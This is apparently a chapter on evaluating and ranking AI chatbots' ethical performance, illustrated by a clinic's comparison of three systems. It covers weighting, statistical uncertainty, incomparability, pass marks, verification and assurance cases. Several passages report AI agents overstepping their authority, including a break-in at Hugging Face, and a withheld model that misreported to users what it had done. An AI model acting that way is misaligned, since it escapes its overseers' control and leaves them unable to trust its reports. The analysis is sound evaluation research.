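One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B dominates C because it passed more cases on honesty (84 to 80), avoiding harm (85 to 82) and equal treatment (86 to 80), and the same number on respect (85). No set of weights can put C ahead, and neither can the geometric mean or the rule that judges each chatbot by its worst result. To rank B above C, the clinic only has to accept that these are the right measures and that passing more cases is better.

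A is better than B and C on three measures and worse on avoiding harm, so dominance doesn't settle where it belongs. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. (Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about methods that must rank every pair.)

Dominance also works for the nurse's grades. One chatbot stochastically dominates another if, for every grade, at least as large a share of its replies earn that grade or higher. No coding that keeps the grades in order can then give it a lower mean. Statisticians have extended this to mixed scales, such as grades for tone alongside counts of harmful replies. On these scales, one system dominates another if it scores at least as high under every coding that keeps the order of the grades and the sizes of the counts.

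Dominance becomes rarer as the list of measures grows. If the clinic adds a measure for admitting uncertainty, and C passes 90 cases to B's 88, B no longer dominates C, though few people would think those two cases outweigh B's better results on the other measures. C's vendor would have a good reason to suggest such a measure, so the clinic should settle its list before the test.

### Trying a range of weights

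As before, let *w* be the weight on avoiding harm, with the rest split equally among the other three measures. A's lead over B is then 9.67 − 34.67*w* points, which reaches zero when *w* is about 0.28.

Few people can say whether a weight of 0.28 is too high or too low, so it helps to express the weight, *w*, as a trade-off. With these weights, one more pass on avoiding harm makes up for 3*w*/(1 − *w*) more failures on another measure, such as honesty.

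| Weight on avoiding harm | Dishonest replies that one fewer harmful reply makes up for | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.75 | A, by 2.7 points |
| 0.25 | 1 | A, by 1.0 |
| 0.30 | 1.3 | B, by 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 3 | B, by 7.7 |
| 0.60 | 4.5 | B, by 11.1 |

If people can defend weights from 0.3 to 0.6, B is ahead at all of them, and the clinic can call B better on these results. If they can defend weights from 0.2 to 0.5, A is ahead at 0.2 and B at 0.5, so the clinic can't call either one better.

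Splitting the remaining weight equally is also a choice, but it matters less. The ranking reverses at a weight of 0.31 if all the rest goes to honesty, and at 0.24 if it all goes to equal treatment. At a weight of 0.3, A can overtake B only if honesty gets more than half of the total weight. With the geometric mean and an equal split, the ranking reverses at 0.24.

The clinic can find the range by asking nurses, patients and ethicists how they would make this trade-off and why. A weight of 0.2 implies that a harmful reply matters less than a dishonest one. That is defensible if most of A's 40 harmful replies were poor advice about sunburn, but not if A told overdose patients to go to bed. After reading the 40 replies, the clinic might therefore raise the bottom of the range above 0.28 and reach a verdict that it could not reach from the totals alone.

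A tester can also force or avoid a verdict by choosing the range of weights. With a single weight, the tester can rank every pair of systems. With a range from 0 to 1, the tester can rank few pairs except those in which one system dominates the other. The clinic should write down its range and its reasons before anyone sees the results, and change the range afterwards only for a reason it is willing to publish.

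A clinic can know which system to buy even when a range of weights leaves some systems unranked. A's lead over C is 13 − 35*w*, which reaches zero when *w* is about 0.37. Weights from 0.3 to 0.6 fall on both sides of that point, so they don't settle whether A or C is better. This doesn't affect the clinic's choice, because B is better than both.

### What chance can do to a comparison

With only 100 cases per measure, even dominance may be due to chance. If B and C were equally good, each passing 85% of all possible cases on every measure, one would still appear to dominate the other in about one test in six. And if the true rates were exactly those the clinic found, B would dominate C in only about 29% of repeat tests with new cases, partly because the two have equal rates on respect.

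These figures treat the two chatbots' results as independent. If the clinic gives both chatbots the same messages, it can compare them on the cases that only one passed, which usually gives a clearer answer. Suppose B passed all 80 of the honesty cases that C passed, and four more. If the two were equally honest, all four of those cases would favour the same chatbot one time in eight. That is weak evidence for B, but it is stronger than if B alone had passed 14 cases and C alone had passed 10, also a difference of four.

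The clinic can check whether B might be worse than C on respect by more than a margin it cares about, such as three points, though no test can prove that the two chatbots are exactly equal. With 100 cases, the 95% margin of error for that comparison is about ten points either way. Reducing it to three points would take about 1,100 cases.

Chance also affects the comparison of A and B. The next table shows the weights on avoiding harm at which one chatbot's lead would exceed its 95% margin of error. These figures hold if the pass rates stay the same, the results are independent, and the other measures share the remaining weight equally.

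| Cases per measure | A is clearly ahead below | B is clearly ahead above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The verdict for B at weights from 0.3 to 0.6 is less secure than it looked. At 0.3, B leads by 0.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly five. The clinic would need about 4,400 cases per measure to be confident of that lead. In the 100 it has, B is ahead throughout the range, but the evidence is clear only for weights above 0.45.

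### Comparing without an ideal

The idea of ranking what one can and leaving the rest unranked owes much to the economist Amartya Sen. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), a talk about his book of the same name, he describes three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. Each has a reasonable claim, and Sen thinks more than one principle may survive critical examination.

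People who hold different principles can still agree that slavery is unjust, though they may not agree on whether a top tax rate of 40% is more or less just than one of 41%. B and C are like the first case, since every weighting favours B or leaves them level. A and B are unranked, but unlike the two tax rates they are far apart, differing by 25 harmful replies in 100.

Sen also argues that we can compare two options without knowing the best one. La Vie des idées, a French online review, quotes him as calling the contrary view "deeply odd". We can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. Similarly, the clinic can compare B with C without describing a perfectly ethical chatbot.

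*Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a reply to Sen on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objects that this kind of work also has to settle how to weigh principles against each other, and that it needs a theory of the ideal. The point about weighing applies to A and B, which the clinic can't compare until it knows which weights people can defend. But the weights may not require an ideal. A nurse can say how many dishonest replies she would accept to prevent a harmful one without picturing a perfect chatbot.

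Engineers and planners use outranking methods, which compare options two at a time and can leave a pair unranked. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) lists these methods among the usual ways to decide between options judged on several criteria. In a common version, one option outranks another if it is at least as good on enough of the criteria and not far worse on any.

Suppose the clinic ranks one system above another only if it leads on at least three of the four measures and trails by no more than 20 points on any measure. A leads B on three measures but trails by 25 points on avoiding harm, and B leads only on that measure, so neither outranks the other. Someone still has to choose the 20-point limit, and with a limit of 30, A would outrank B.

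### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a nurse has read all the replies and still can't say that A is better than C, or that C is better than A. She might conclude that they are equally good. The small-improvement argument shows why that may be a mistake:

1. A is neither better nor worse than C.
2. B is better than C.
3. B is not better than A.
4. So A and C are not equally good.

If A and C were equally good, B would be better than A because it is better than C. But the nurse doesn't think B is better than A. Someone who finds every weight from 0.2 to 0.5 defensible could hold all three of her views.

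Philosophers usually use a much smaller improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If neither career seems better, slightly improving the legal one doesn't seem to make it the better choice. Chang compares careers as a corporate lawyer and a philosopher, and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made the legal one the better choice.

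Such cases may arise because the values involved are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. But two options that involve different values can still be easy to compare. A chatbot that deceives one patient in a thousand is better than one that injures half its patients, even if no common unit measures both deceit and injury.

The argument depends on the nurse's judgement that neither chatbot is better. A colleague who gives avoiding harm a weight of exactly 0.4 would reject her first step, because C then scores one point higher than A. Philosophers who accept that such judgements are common still disagree about what explains them.

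### Incomparable or on a par

Raz concludes that the options are incomparable, meaning that no comparative relation holds between them. On this view, the nurse hasn't overlooked anything. The question of whether A or C is better overall has no answer, although the question of which is more honest does.

Chang thinks Raz's conclusion is premature because it assumes that if two things are comparable, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. She proposes a fourth relation, parity. Two things are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

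Chang's argument for parity supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly less creative than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. Applying this to each step back up the line, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

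The clinic could make a similar series of versions of A, each with one pass fewer than the one before, until the last fails nearly every case. B is plainly better than that last version. If gaining or losing one pass can't make two comparable chatbots incomparable, then B is also comparable with A.

This looks like the old puzzle that if losing one hair never makes a man bald, then a man with no hair isn't bald either. Chang recognizes the resemblance but argues that her cases are different.

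### Vague or unknown

The philosopher John Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald" or "red". We can make a vague word precise in several acceptable ways, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true in all of them. We can treat each weight from 0.2 to 0.5 as one way of making "better" precise. B is then definitely better than C, but it is indefinite whether B is better than A.

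Broome once relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if it is definitely false that A is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is definitely better. This would rule out pairs where definitely neither is better and they are definitely not equal.

He has since accepted a counterexample from Luke Elson, who imagines that his only preference about holiday destinations is for large countries. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, so France must be definitely large. By the same reasoning, comparing France with China implies that France is definitely not large.

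Broome now gives more importance to the fact that such comparisons change by degrees. With 85 passes on avoiding harm, B leads A at weights above 0.28, and with 90 it would lead at weights above 0.24. B seems to get steadily closer to being better than A, which is easy to explain if a growing share of the acceptable weights favours it. If it were definitely false that either system is better, it would be harder to say what B was getting closer to. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive.

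*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, and Chang has granted that the argument alone is consistent with either. She replies that drawing an arbitrary line settles a vague case. Once we stipulate that a man with fewer than 5,000 hairs is bald, there is nothing left to argue about. But if the clinic stipulated a weight of 0.27, the staff could still sensibly argue about which chatbot treats patients better.

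Other philosophers think that one option is better, or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Chang replies that someone who has tasted a coffee and a tea can know that neither tastes better to her, even though a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea and still not better than the coffee. Chang also imagines an appointments committee that studies two philosophers' writings thoroughly and finds neither more talented. The committee has positive evidence for that conclusion and isn't just short of information.

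The clinic is in a weaker position than either. Its nurse has less authority on which chatbot is better for patients than on which drink she enjoys more, and 100 cases per measure are far from a complete record. For now, ignorance must be at least part of the explanation.

| If the explanation is | The evaluator should report |
|---|---|
| Incomparability | The profiles, and that there is no overall comparison |
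| Parity | That neither is better, and that their differences matter too much to call it a tie |
| Vagueness | The range of weights, and where in it the order turns |
| Ignorance | How confident the evaluator is in each ranking, and what evidence is missing |

For the last row, Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests some wording. He wants AI systems that make high-stakes decisions to use partial orderings, or statements such as "we're 70% sure that A is better". An evaluator could use the same statements, as long as she can explain where the 70% comes from. The share of the weights that favour A isn't that probability unless she has reason to think all the weights in the range are equally likely to be right.

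The clinic can publish its results without settling this dispute because, whichever explanation is right, it has no grounds to announce that A is better than B or that they tied. The explanation matters more when the clinic decides whether to study more cases, since these might reveal a ranking it doesn't yet know but won't make a vague word precise.

### What a list of undominated systems leaves out

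Many engineers discard every option that another one dominates and present the rest, which they call the Pareto frontier, without choosing among them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a simulation of hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers. The researchers compared the policies on results including total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. They could eliminate the dominated policies, but they left the choice among the others to policymakers.

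For the clinic, A and B are both on the frontier. This means only that each is better than the other on some measure, and one might still be much better overall. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Preventing the Holocaust is much better overall, but neither option dominates, because each provides something the other doesn't.

The frontier also can't show whether two options are equally good. Suppose one basket holds three apples and four oranges, and another holds one apple and seven oranges. Neither basket dominates the other. One shopper may value them exactly equally, so adding an apple to either basket would make the shopper prefer that one. Another shopper may have no preference, even after an apple is added to one of the baskets. The frontier is the same for both shoppers because they differ only in their preferences, not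 in the baskets they are comparing.

To find out which situation it is in, the clinic has to ask people about improved versions. For example, it could ask a nurse who has no preference between A and B whether she would prefer B to A if B passed one more honesty case. If she would, she may regard the original A and B as equal. If she wouldn't, it would be wrong to record her first answer as a tie.

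Many surveys don't let her say that she can't rank two options. Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of replies and make them pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that someone forced to choose between replies she finds incomparable may choose differently next time, so a system that learns from her choices will treat her as irrational. The clinic's form should have separate boxes for "equally good" and "I can't rank these".

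### Who should settle a hard choice

Chang and others call a choice hard when each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems better overall. Raz's lawyer faces such a choice about his own life, whereas the clinic is choosing for its patients. If it installs A, a patient in crisis may get a harmful reply, and if it installs B, more patients will get dishonest replies.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that hard choices in AI are political. They apply Chang's idea of parity to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. In their view, developers should notice when a hard choice is coming and give the people affected a way to influence it, rather than make it on their behalf. They particularly value dissent, since an objection can reveal a problem with a system that its developers had treated as settled.

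For the clinic, this means neither vendor should decide how much weight to give avoiding harm. Patients, including some who have written to the clinic in a crisis, should have a say, and they should be able to object both before and after the chatbot launches.

A group can disagree, however, even when nobody in it faces a hard choice. Suppose half the patients would set the weight at exactly 0.2 and the other half at exactly 0.5. Each patient has a clear favourite, but the two halves disagree. Discussion may only make them firmer in their views, and the clinic will need a fair way to decide, such as a vote. If every patient were instead unsure between 0.2 and 0.5, the range would be the same, but discussion might bring them closer together. Anyone who reports a range should therefore say whether it reflects disagreement or doubt.

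### Choosing without a ranking

The clinic has to choose one system, and a partial ordering may not tell it which. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, raises the same objection to AI systems that keep a Pareto frontier instead of a single score. When such a system acts, it has to pick one option by using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person, so Spizzirri thinks the frontier only postpones the problem.

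Asking a person every time is impractical for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour, but the clinic has weeks to make one decision. The harder part of the objection is that any choice between A and B seems unjustified unless it depends on a weight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sen the view that a choice can be justified as long as no alternative is better. This is a weaker requirement than being at least as good as every alternative, because some options can't be ranked against each other. If the defensible weights run from 0.2 to 0.5, the partial ordering rules out C by this standard, because B is better, but the clinic may install either A or B.

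Chang disagrees in part. She thinks reasons can justify a choice only between comparable options, so for her it matters a lot whether A and B are incomparable or on a par. If they are on a par, she thinks the chooser can create a reason to pick one by committing to it.

Choosing a system doesn't necessarily reveal a weight, though Bontempi might say it does. He describes a self-driving car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert, where collisions are unlikely. In his view, an Italian who accepts the same driving style in the middle of Naples implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the car's designers intended. By this reasoning, a clinic that installs A gives avoiding harm a weight below 0.28. But this holds only if the clinic has an exact weight and acts on it. If the staff think that anything from 0.2 to 0.5 is reasonable, and choose A because its vendor offers better support,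 their choice doesn't show that their weight is below 0.28. They are still responsible for A's harmful replies.

Whether the clinic may toss a coin depends on what is at stake. Wang thinks a coin toss would be fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but unfitting for the student Jean-Paul Sartre described, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The clinic's choice is closer to the student's because patients could get hurt.

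The clinic also has alternatives to tossing a coin. Eckersley lists several responses for an AI agent that can't rank its options, including doing nothing, asking a human, searching for a clearly better option, and doing research to break the tie. The clinic could ask A's vendor to reduce the harmful replies and then retest it, or it could use A to explain leaflets and B to answer questions about symptoms.

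Without a ranking, the clinic could make a series of permissible switches and end up with a worse chatbot than it started with. Suppose it installs B and replaces it a year later with A, which is allowed because neither is better. The year after that, it replaces A with C, which is also allowed because weights from 0.2 to 0.5 leave those two unranked. The clinic now uses C, even though B dominates it. It can easily avoid this by keeping its old results and never switching to a chatbot that is worse than one it has already used and could still have.

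### A model comparison statement

If the defensible weights run from 0.2 to 0.5, the clinic could publish something like this:

In September we compared chatbots A (version 4.1), B (version 2.3) and C (version 1.8) for answering patients' messages at night, with no nurse checking the replies. Each answered the same 400 messages, 100 for each of four measures. Five hospital ethicists, who did not know which chatbot had written a reply, decided whether it passed. B did at least as well as C on every measure and better on three, but with so few cases, C could still be better on some. We have not ranked A against B. A passed more cases on honesty (95 to 84), respect for patients' choices (95 to 85) and equal treatment (94 to 86), but B passed more on avoiding harm (85 to 60). Before the test, nurses, patients and ethicists gave reasons for putting between 20% and 50% of the weight on avoiding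 harm. They disagreed, and several were unsure. If the other measures share the rest equally, A leads when avoiding harm gets less than 28% and B leads when it gets more, though between 15% and 45% either lead could be due to chance. We have not ranked A against C either, because their order reverses when avoiding harm gets 37%. We also did not decide how many dishonest replies it would be worth accepting to prevent one harmful reply.

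## Deciding when a system is ethical enough

The clinic's comparison puts B ahead of C and leaves A unranked, but the manager can't tell from it whether any of the three should answer a patient at three in the morning. All of them might be good enough for that job, or none. One of the questions Dennis and colleagues say their field has to answer is how adequate a system's ethical reasoning is for the needs of a particular society or context. To answer it, the clinic needs a success criterion, a condition stated before testing under which a chatbot counts as ethical enough for a given use.

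### Better than the last one

Developers often report how much a model has improved rather than whether it is ethical enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. A fall from 48% to 20% would also have been a large improvement, but few people would want an agent that oversteps one time in five. A new model could also be slightly worse than an excellent predecessor and still be fit for use.

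Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a report on a cheaper model, contains both kinds of finding. OpenAI defined its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in a document dated April 2025. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved. Anyone can read that definition and argue about whether Terra meets it. Meeting it is a reason for stricter safeguards, not a pass. On staying within scope and admitting limitations, the report says only that Terra does better than GPT-5.6 Terra.

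The clinic should write its criterion down before anyone sees the results. A manager who already knows the scores can set the minimum for avoiding harm at 60, which A meets, or at 83, which only B meets. She can do this without being dishonest, because either number can seem reasonable once she knows which chatbot it favours. She should also decide in advance who marks the replies, how many attempts a vendor gets, and how to allow for chance differences in the scores.

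### A floor on every measure

Suppose the clinic decided before the test that a chatbot must pass at least 75 of the 100 cases on each measure. A fails because it passed only 60 of the harm cases, although its mean of 86 is the highest of the three. The clinic couldn't say whether A was better or worse than B, but it can now reject A. B and C both pass, so C counts as ethical enough even though B scores higher under every set of weights.

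These are results from a sample, and the true pass rates may be lower. The clinic could therefore require the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval to clear 75. The interval is a range of true rates that fit the result, and its lower end is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. For avoiding harm, B's 85 passes give a range from 76.7% to 90.7%, and C's 82 give 73.3% to 88.3%. The table shows the lower end for every result.

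| System | Honesty | Avoiding harm | Respect for the user's choices | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.8 | 50.2 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| B | 75.6 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| C | 71.1 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 71.1 |

By this rule B passes and C fails. C's true rates may well be above 75%, but the clinic doesn't have enough evidence yet to show it. C would pass with the same measured rates over 1,000 cases per measure.

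The choice between the two rules depends on whether the clinic would rather risk accepting an inadequate chatbot or rejecting an adequate one. If it uses the observed rates, a chatbot with a true rate of 70% on one measure has about a one in six chance of clearing that measure's floor. The stricter rule requires 84 passes, which makes this very unlikely. But B passed exactly 84 honesty cases. If its true rates match the ones the clinic found, and the measures are independent, B would clear all four floors under the stricter rule in only about one repeat test in five. With 1,000 cases per measure, it would clear them nearly every time.

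Floors are easy to understand, and they prevent a vendor from making up for harmful advice with politeness. But if the floor is 75 passes in 100 harm cases, a chatbot with 74 fails and one with 75 succeeds, though they hardly differ. The choice of floor also needs to be justified, because a floor of 75 allows harmful replies in a quarter of the harm cases. That might be acceptable if the cases are unusually difficult and the harm is slight, but not if a quarter of overdose patients would get dangerous advice.

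### Acts that must never occur

For the gravest failures, the clinic may prefer a short list of forbidden acts. For example, the chatbot must never tell someone who has taken an overdose to wait until morning, and it must never send a patient's notes to his employer. If it does any of these things even once, it fails, however good its other results are. Many nurses think of some of their own duties this way.

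The rules on such lists can conflict. If the chatbot must never reveal a secret and must never leave anyone in danger, it can't obey both rules when a patient says he is planning to hurt his wife. A chatbot that refuses to answer anything will satisfy most prohibitions, so the clinic also needs minimum standards for helpfulness.

The bigger difficulty is that no test can show that something never happens. Suppose the chatbot gets through 300 overdose messages without a violation. If its true violation rate were *p* and the trials were independent, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)^300. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 clean trials are still compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 10,000 violations in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives roughly the highest rate still compatible with them. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000,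 the clinic would need about 30,000 clean trials.

How much evidence OpenAI's 0% provides depends on the number of trials and how different they are. After 20 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 14%. Testing 300 rewordings of the same ten messages provides much less evidence than testing 300 separate messages.

The clinic can learn more from its trials by choosing the test messages deliberately. If one message in a thousand is about an overdose, a random sample of 300 will probably contain none. If the clinic instead tests the chatbot on 300 overdose messages and it handles them all correctly, the clinic can conclude that the chatbot probably mishandles no more than about 1% of such messages, or ten in every million messages overall.

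### Do rare cases defeat testing?

Testers can target only the dangers they have thought of. LaCroix and Luccioni base a second argument against ethics benchmarks on this, one that they think holds even if there are moral facts:

1. A system in use may face a potentially infinite number of situations, and no set of examples can include them all.
2. The missing situations are mostly rare, but with enough uses, anything that can happen will happen.
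3. So the system will eventually meet a situation unlike any it has seen.
4. A chess program that responds badly to a new position loses a game, but a system whose possible actions include immoral ones may hurt someone.

They add that developers' usual fixes don't generalize. For instance, after Google's photo software labelled two African Americans as gorillas, the company removed that label from the software's options, which prevents that mistake but not others.

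LaCroix and Luccioni show that no test can certify good conduct in every situation, but their conclusion that benchmarking ethics is impossible goes too far. A drug trial can't include every possible patient, yet it still gives a useful estimate of how often the drug causes harm. Similarly, if the clinic draws its test messages at random from the ones it receives, strange messages will turn up about as often as they do in practice, and the failure rate will include them.

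How soon a rare failure is likely to occur also matters, and that depends on how many messages the system handles. If a failure happens once in ten million messages, a clinic that gets 20,000 messages a year would see it once every 500 years on average, while a company whose model answers ten million messages a day would see it about once a day.

The argument is more serious when a single failure would be a catastrophe, or when future situations will differ from past ones. OpenAI built its test of overstepping after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. A developer can test for a danger after seeing it, but by then the harm may already have happened. A longer test does little to prevent such failures. The clinic would do better to limit what the chatbot can do, for instance by giving it no way to change a prescription.

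### Proving that a rule holds

Formal verification, such as exhaustive checking with a model checker, can sometimes prove properties that sampling can't. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes how researchers used a model checker to prove that any plan an autonomous aircraft selected would violate no ethical concerns or, if it had to violate some, as few as possible.

Nallur objects that such a proof assumes the designers have foreseen the situation. Some rules are also hard to state precisely. The laws of war require the harm of an attack to be proportionate to its aim, and Nallur thinks no known program could judge that. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that fully verifying a complex system is probably unrealistic, partly because components such as neural networks don't work by explicit rules, though verification can still provide some evidence.

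Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never tell an overdose patient to wait until morning. But the clinic could verify a small program that sits between the chatbot and the outside world. Nallur calls such a program a governor. The system submits each planned action to the governor, which blocks any that break a rule. The clinic might prove that no message can go to an address outside its own records. That would keep the notes from the employer, as long as nobody enters the employer's address in those records by mistake.

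A proof covers only the rules someone wrote down. If the clinic forgot to forbid advertising to patients, the chatbot could be formally verified and still advertise to them.

### Matching people, and which people

Another option is to require the chatbot to do at least as well as people. If it would treat patients better than the nurse it replaces, rejecting it means worse care. Tolmeijer and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which could prevent many accidents if they were allowed on the road. Too strict a standard also harms people, though they are harder to identify.

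The result depends on whom the clinic compares B with. Suppose its night nurses pass 88 of the same 100 harm cases. B passes 85, which is slightly worse, but the gap could easily be luck. Hospital ethicists with an hour for each message might pass 97. If the clinic has no night nurse, patients must wait until morning or search the internet, and B could be much better than either. When a chatbot will replace someone, the fair baseline is that person on an ordinary night, tired and with other patients waiting. Otherwise, the clinic should find out what patients do now and use that as the baseline.

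LaCroix and Luccioni warn that comparisons of people and machines are often misguided. Language models with "superhuman" scores have failed on examples with simple negation. In tests on X-rays, a doctor says whether a disease is present, while a program gives a degree of confidence, so the result depends on how much confidence the tester counts as a diagnosis. They mention attempts to make such comparisons fairer, for example by restricting the answers people can give. The clinic could similarly let the nurse see only the patient's message. That would be fair to the chatbot, but normally she might ring the patient back and hear that he is slurring his words.

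Equal averages can also hide different risks. A nurse's wrong idea about a drug affects the patients on her shifts, but the same wrong idea in the chatbot affects patients in every clinic that uses it, all at once. People may also be a poor standard. If the nurses lie to patients in one reply out of ten, matching them doesn't make the chatbot honest enough.

### The moral Turing test as a pass mark

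The moral Turing test uses a human baseline as its pass mark. In the version that *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes, the system has to match an ethicist's answers. The test is attractive because nobody has to agree on a moral theory or write an answer key.

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that a moral Turing test is insufficient because it rewards imitation. A system can pass by deceiving the judges, by reasoning badly in ways they don't notice, or by behaving worse than it could. Suppose a chatbot tells a worried parent that it sat up all night with its own sick daughter. The judges may well take it for a human nurse, so the lie helps it pass the test.

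A chatbot could also fail a moral Turing test because its answers are too good. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, American adults who didn't know who had written a set of moral evaluations generally rated GPT-4's above people's. When asked which ones came from a computer, they guessed right more often than chance, possibly because GPT-4's seemed better. GPT-4 therefore did well in the version of the test where judges choose the better answers and failed the version where they try to identify the machine, but neither result shows how it would treat a patient.

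Arnold and Scheutz would prefer verification, using systems that have a transparent design and explicitly represent the norms behind their decisions. Their criticism of the Turing test seems right, but verification suits a language model badly because its norms, if it has any, are spread over billions of numbers. The clinic could verify the governor this way, but not the replies.

### Setting a pass mark as examiners do

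Examiners of doctors and nurses also have to choose pass marks, and many use the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates.

Suppose a nurse, an ethicist and a patient imagine a barely acceptable night-time adviser and estimate, for four of the harm cases, the percentage chance that it would reply acceptably.

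| Case | Nurse | Ethicist | Patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overdose | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Half doses of blood-pressure tablets | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Alcohol with sleeping pills | 85 | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| A vague hint of suicide | 70 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| **Pass mark** | **85** | **75** | **80** | **80** |

If the other 96 cases were similar, the floor for avoiding harm would be 80. B and C would both clear it on their observed rates, but both would fail if the lower end of the Wilson interval had to clear 80.

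This lets other people question the basis for the pass mark. For example, the nurse may explain that she expects any competent adviser to know about sleeping pills, and the ethicist may revise his estimate. The method also accounts for how difficult the cases are, so a harder test gets a lower pass mark.

Judges may not be able to estimate these chances well, even for human candidates. Examiners have met many trainees who only just deserved to pass, but nobody has comparable experience with chatbots. A chatbot may also be good at cases people find hard and bad at ones they find easy, so "barely acceptable" may not describe any consistent level of ability. Examiners often show judges how real candidates did and let them revise their estimates. The clinic could do this with results from older chatbots, but it should not use results from the three it is considering.

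An average also lets good results in some cases offset failures in others. A chatbot could fail every overdose case and score 80 overall, so the clinic would still need its list of forbidden acts.

### Making an argument for the whole arrangement

A chatbot's safety also depends on safeguards outside these criteria. The clinic relies on the nurse who reads the chatbot's replies, the telephone number on the screen and the rule that children can't sign up. Safety engineers account for such safeguards in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

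In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023), Porter, Habli, McDermid and Kaas extend this method to ethics. The main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, is ethically acceptable. Their pattern supports it with claims based on four principles from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the system brings real benefits.
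- Non-maleficence: the remaining risks of harm are tolerable.
- Respect for autonomy: any limits on people's control over their own lives are tolerable.
- Justice: the benefits, risks and limits fall fairly on everyone affected.

Transparency supports all four, because nobody can assess the claims without information about the system.

For chatbot B, the argument about harm might rest on the 85 passes, the 300 clean overdose trials and the nurse. The argument about justice would have to cover who gets the benefit and who bears the risk. If the clinic saves money while patients with poor English get most of the bad advice, the use may be unacceptable even if the total benefit is large. A floor on each measure wouldn't reveal this unless one of the measures tracked which patients get the bad advice.

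An assurance case has no fixed pass mark, so a reviewer has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Its author usually wants it to be accepted. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. To guard against this, the clinic could pay someone outside the project to look for the weakest step in the argument and try to refute it. That person could start with the claim that the nurse will catch dangerous replies.

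### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also didn't accurately tell users what it had done.

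OpenAI seems to have treated staying within bounds as a minimum requirement when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping short, and Jain said it was difficult to balance that persistence against staying within bounds. OpenAI decided that the improvement in finishing tasks didn't make up for the model being worse at staying within bounds.

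But the published accounts don't give the standard the model had to meet. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which Jain's interviewers at the Wall Street Journal did not identify. OpenAI may have set a fixed minimum, required the new model to be no worse than the last, or relied on the judgement of a few senior people.

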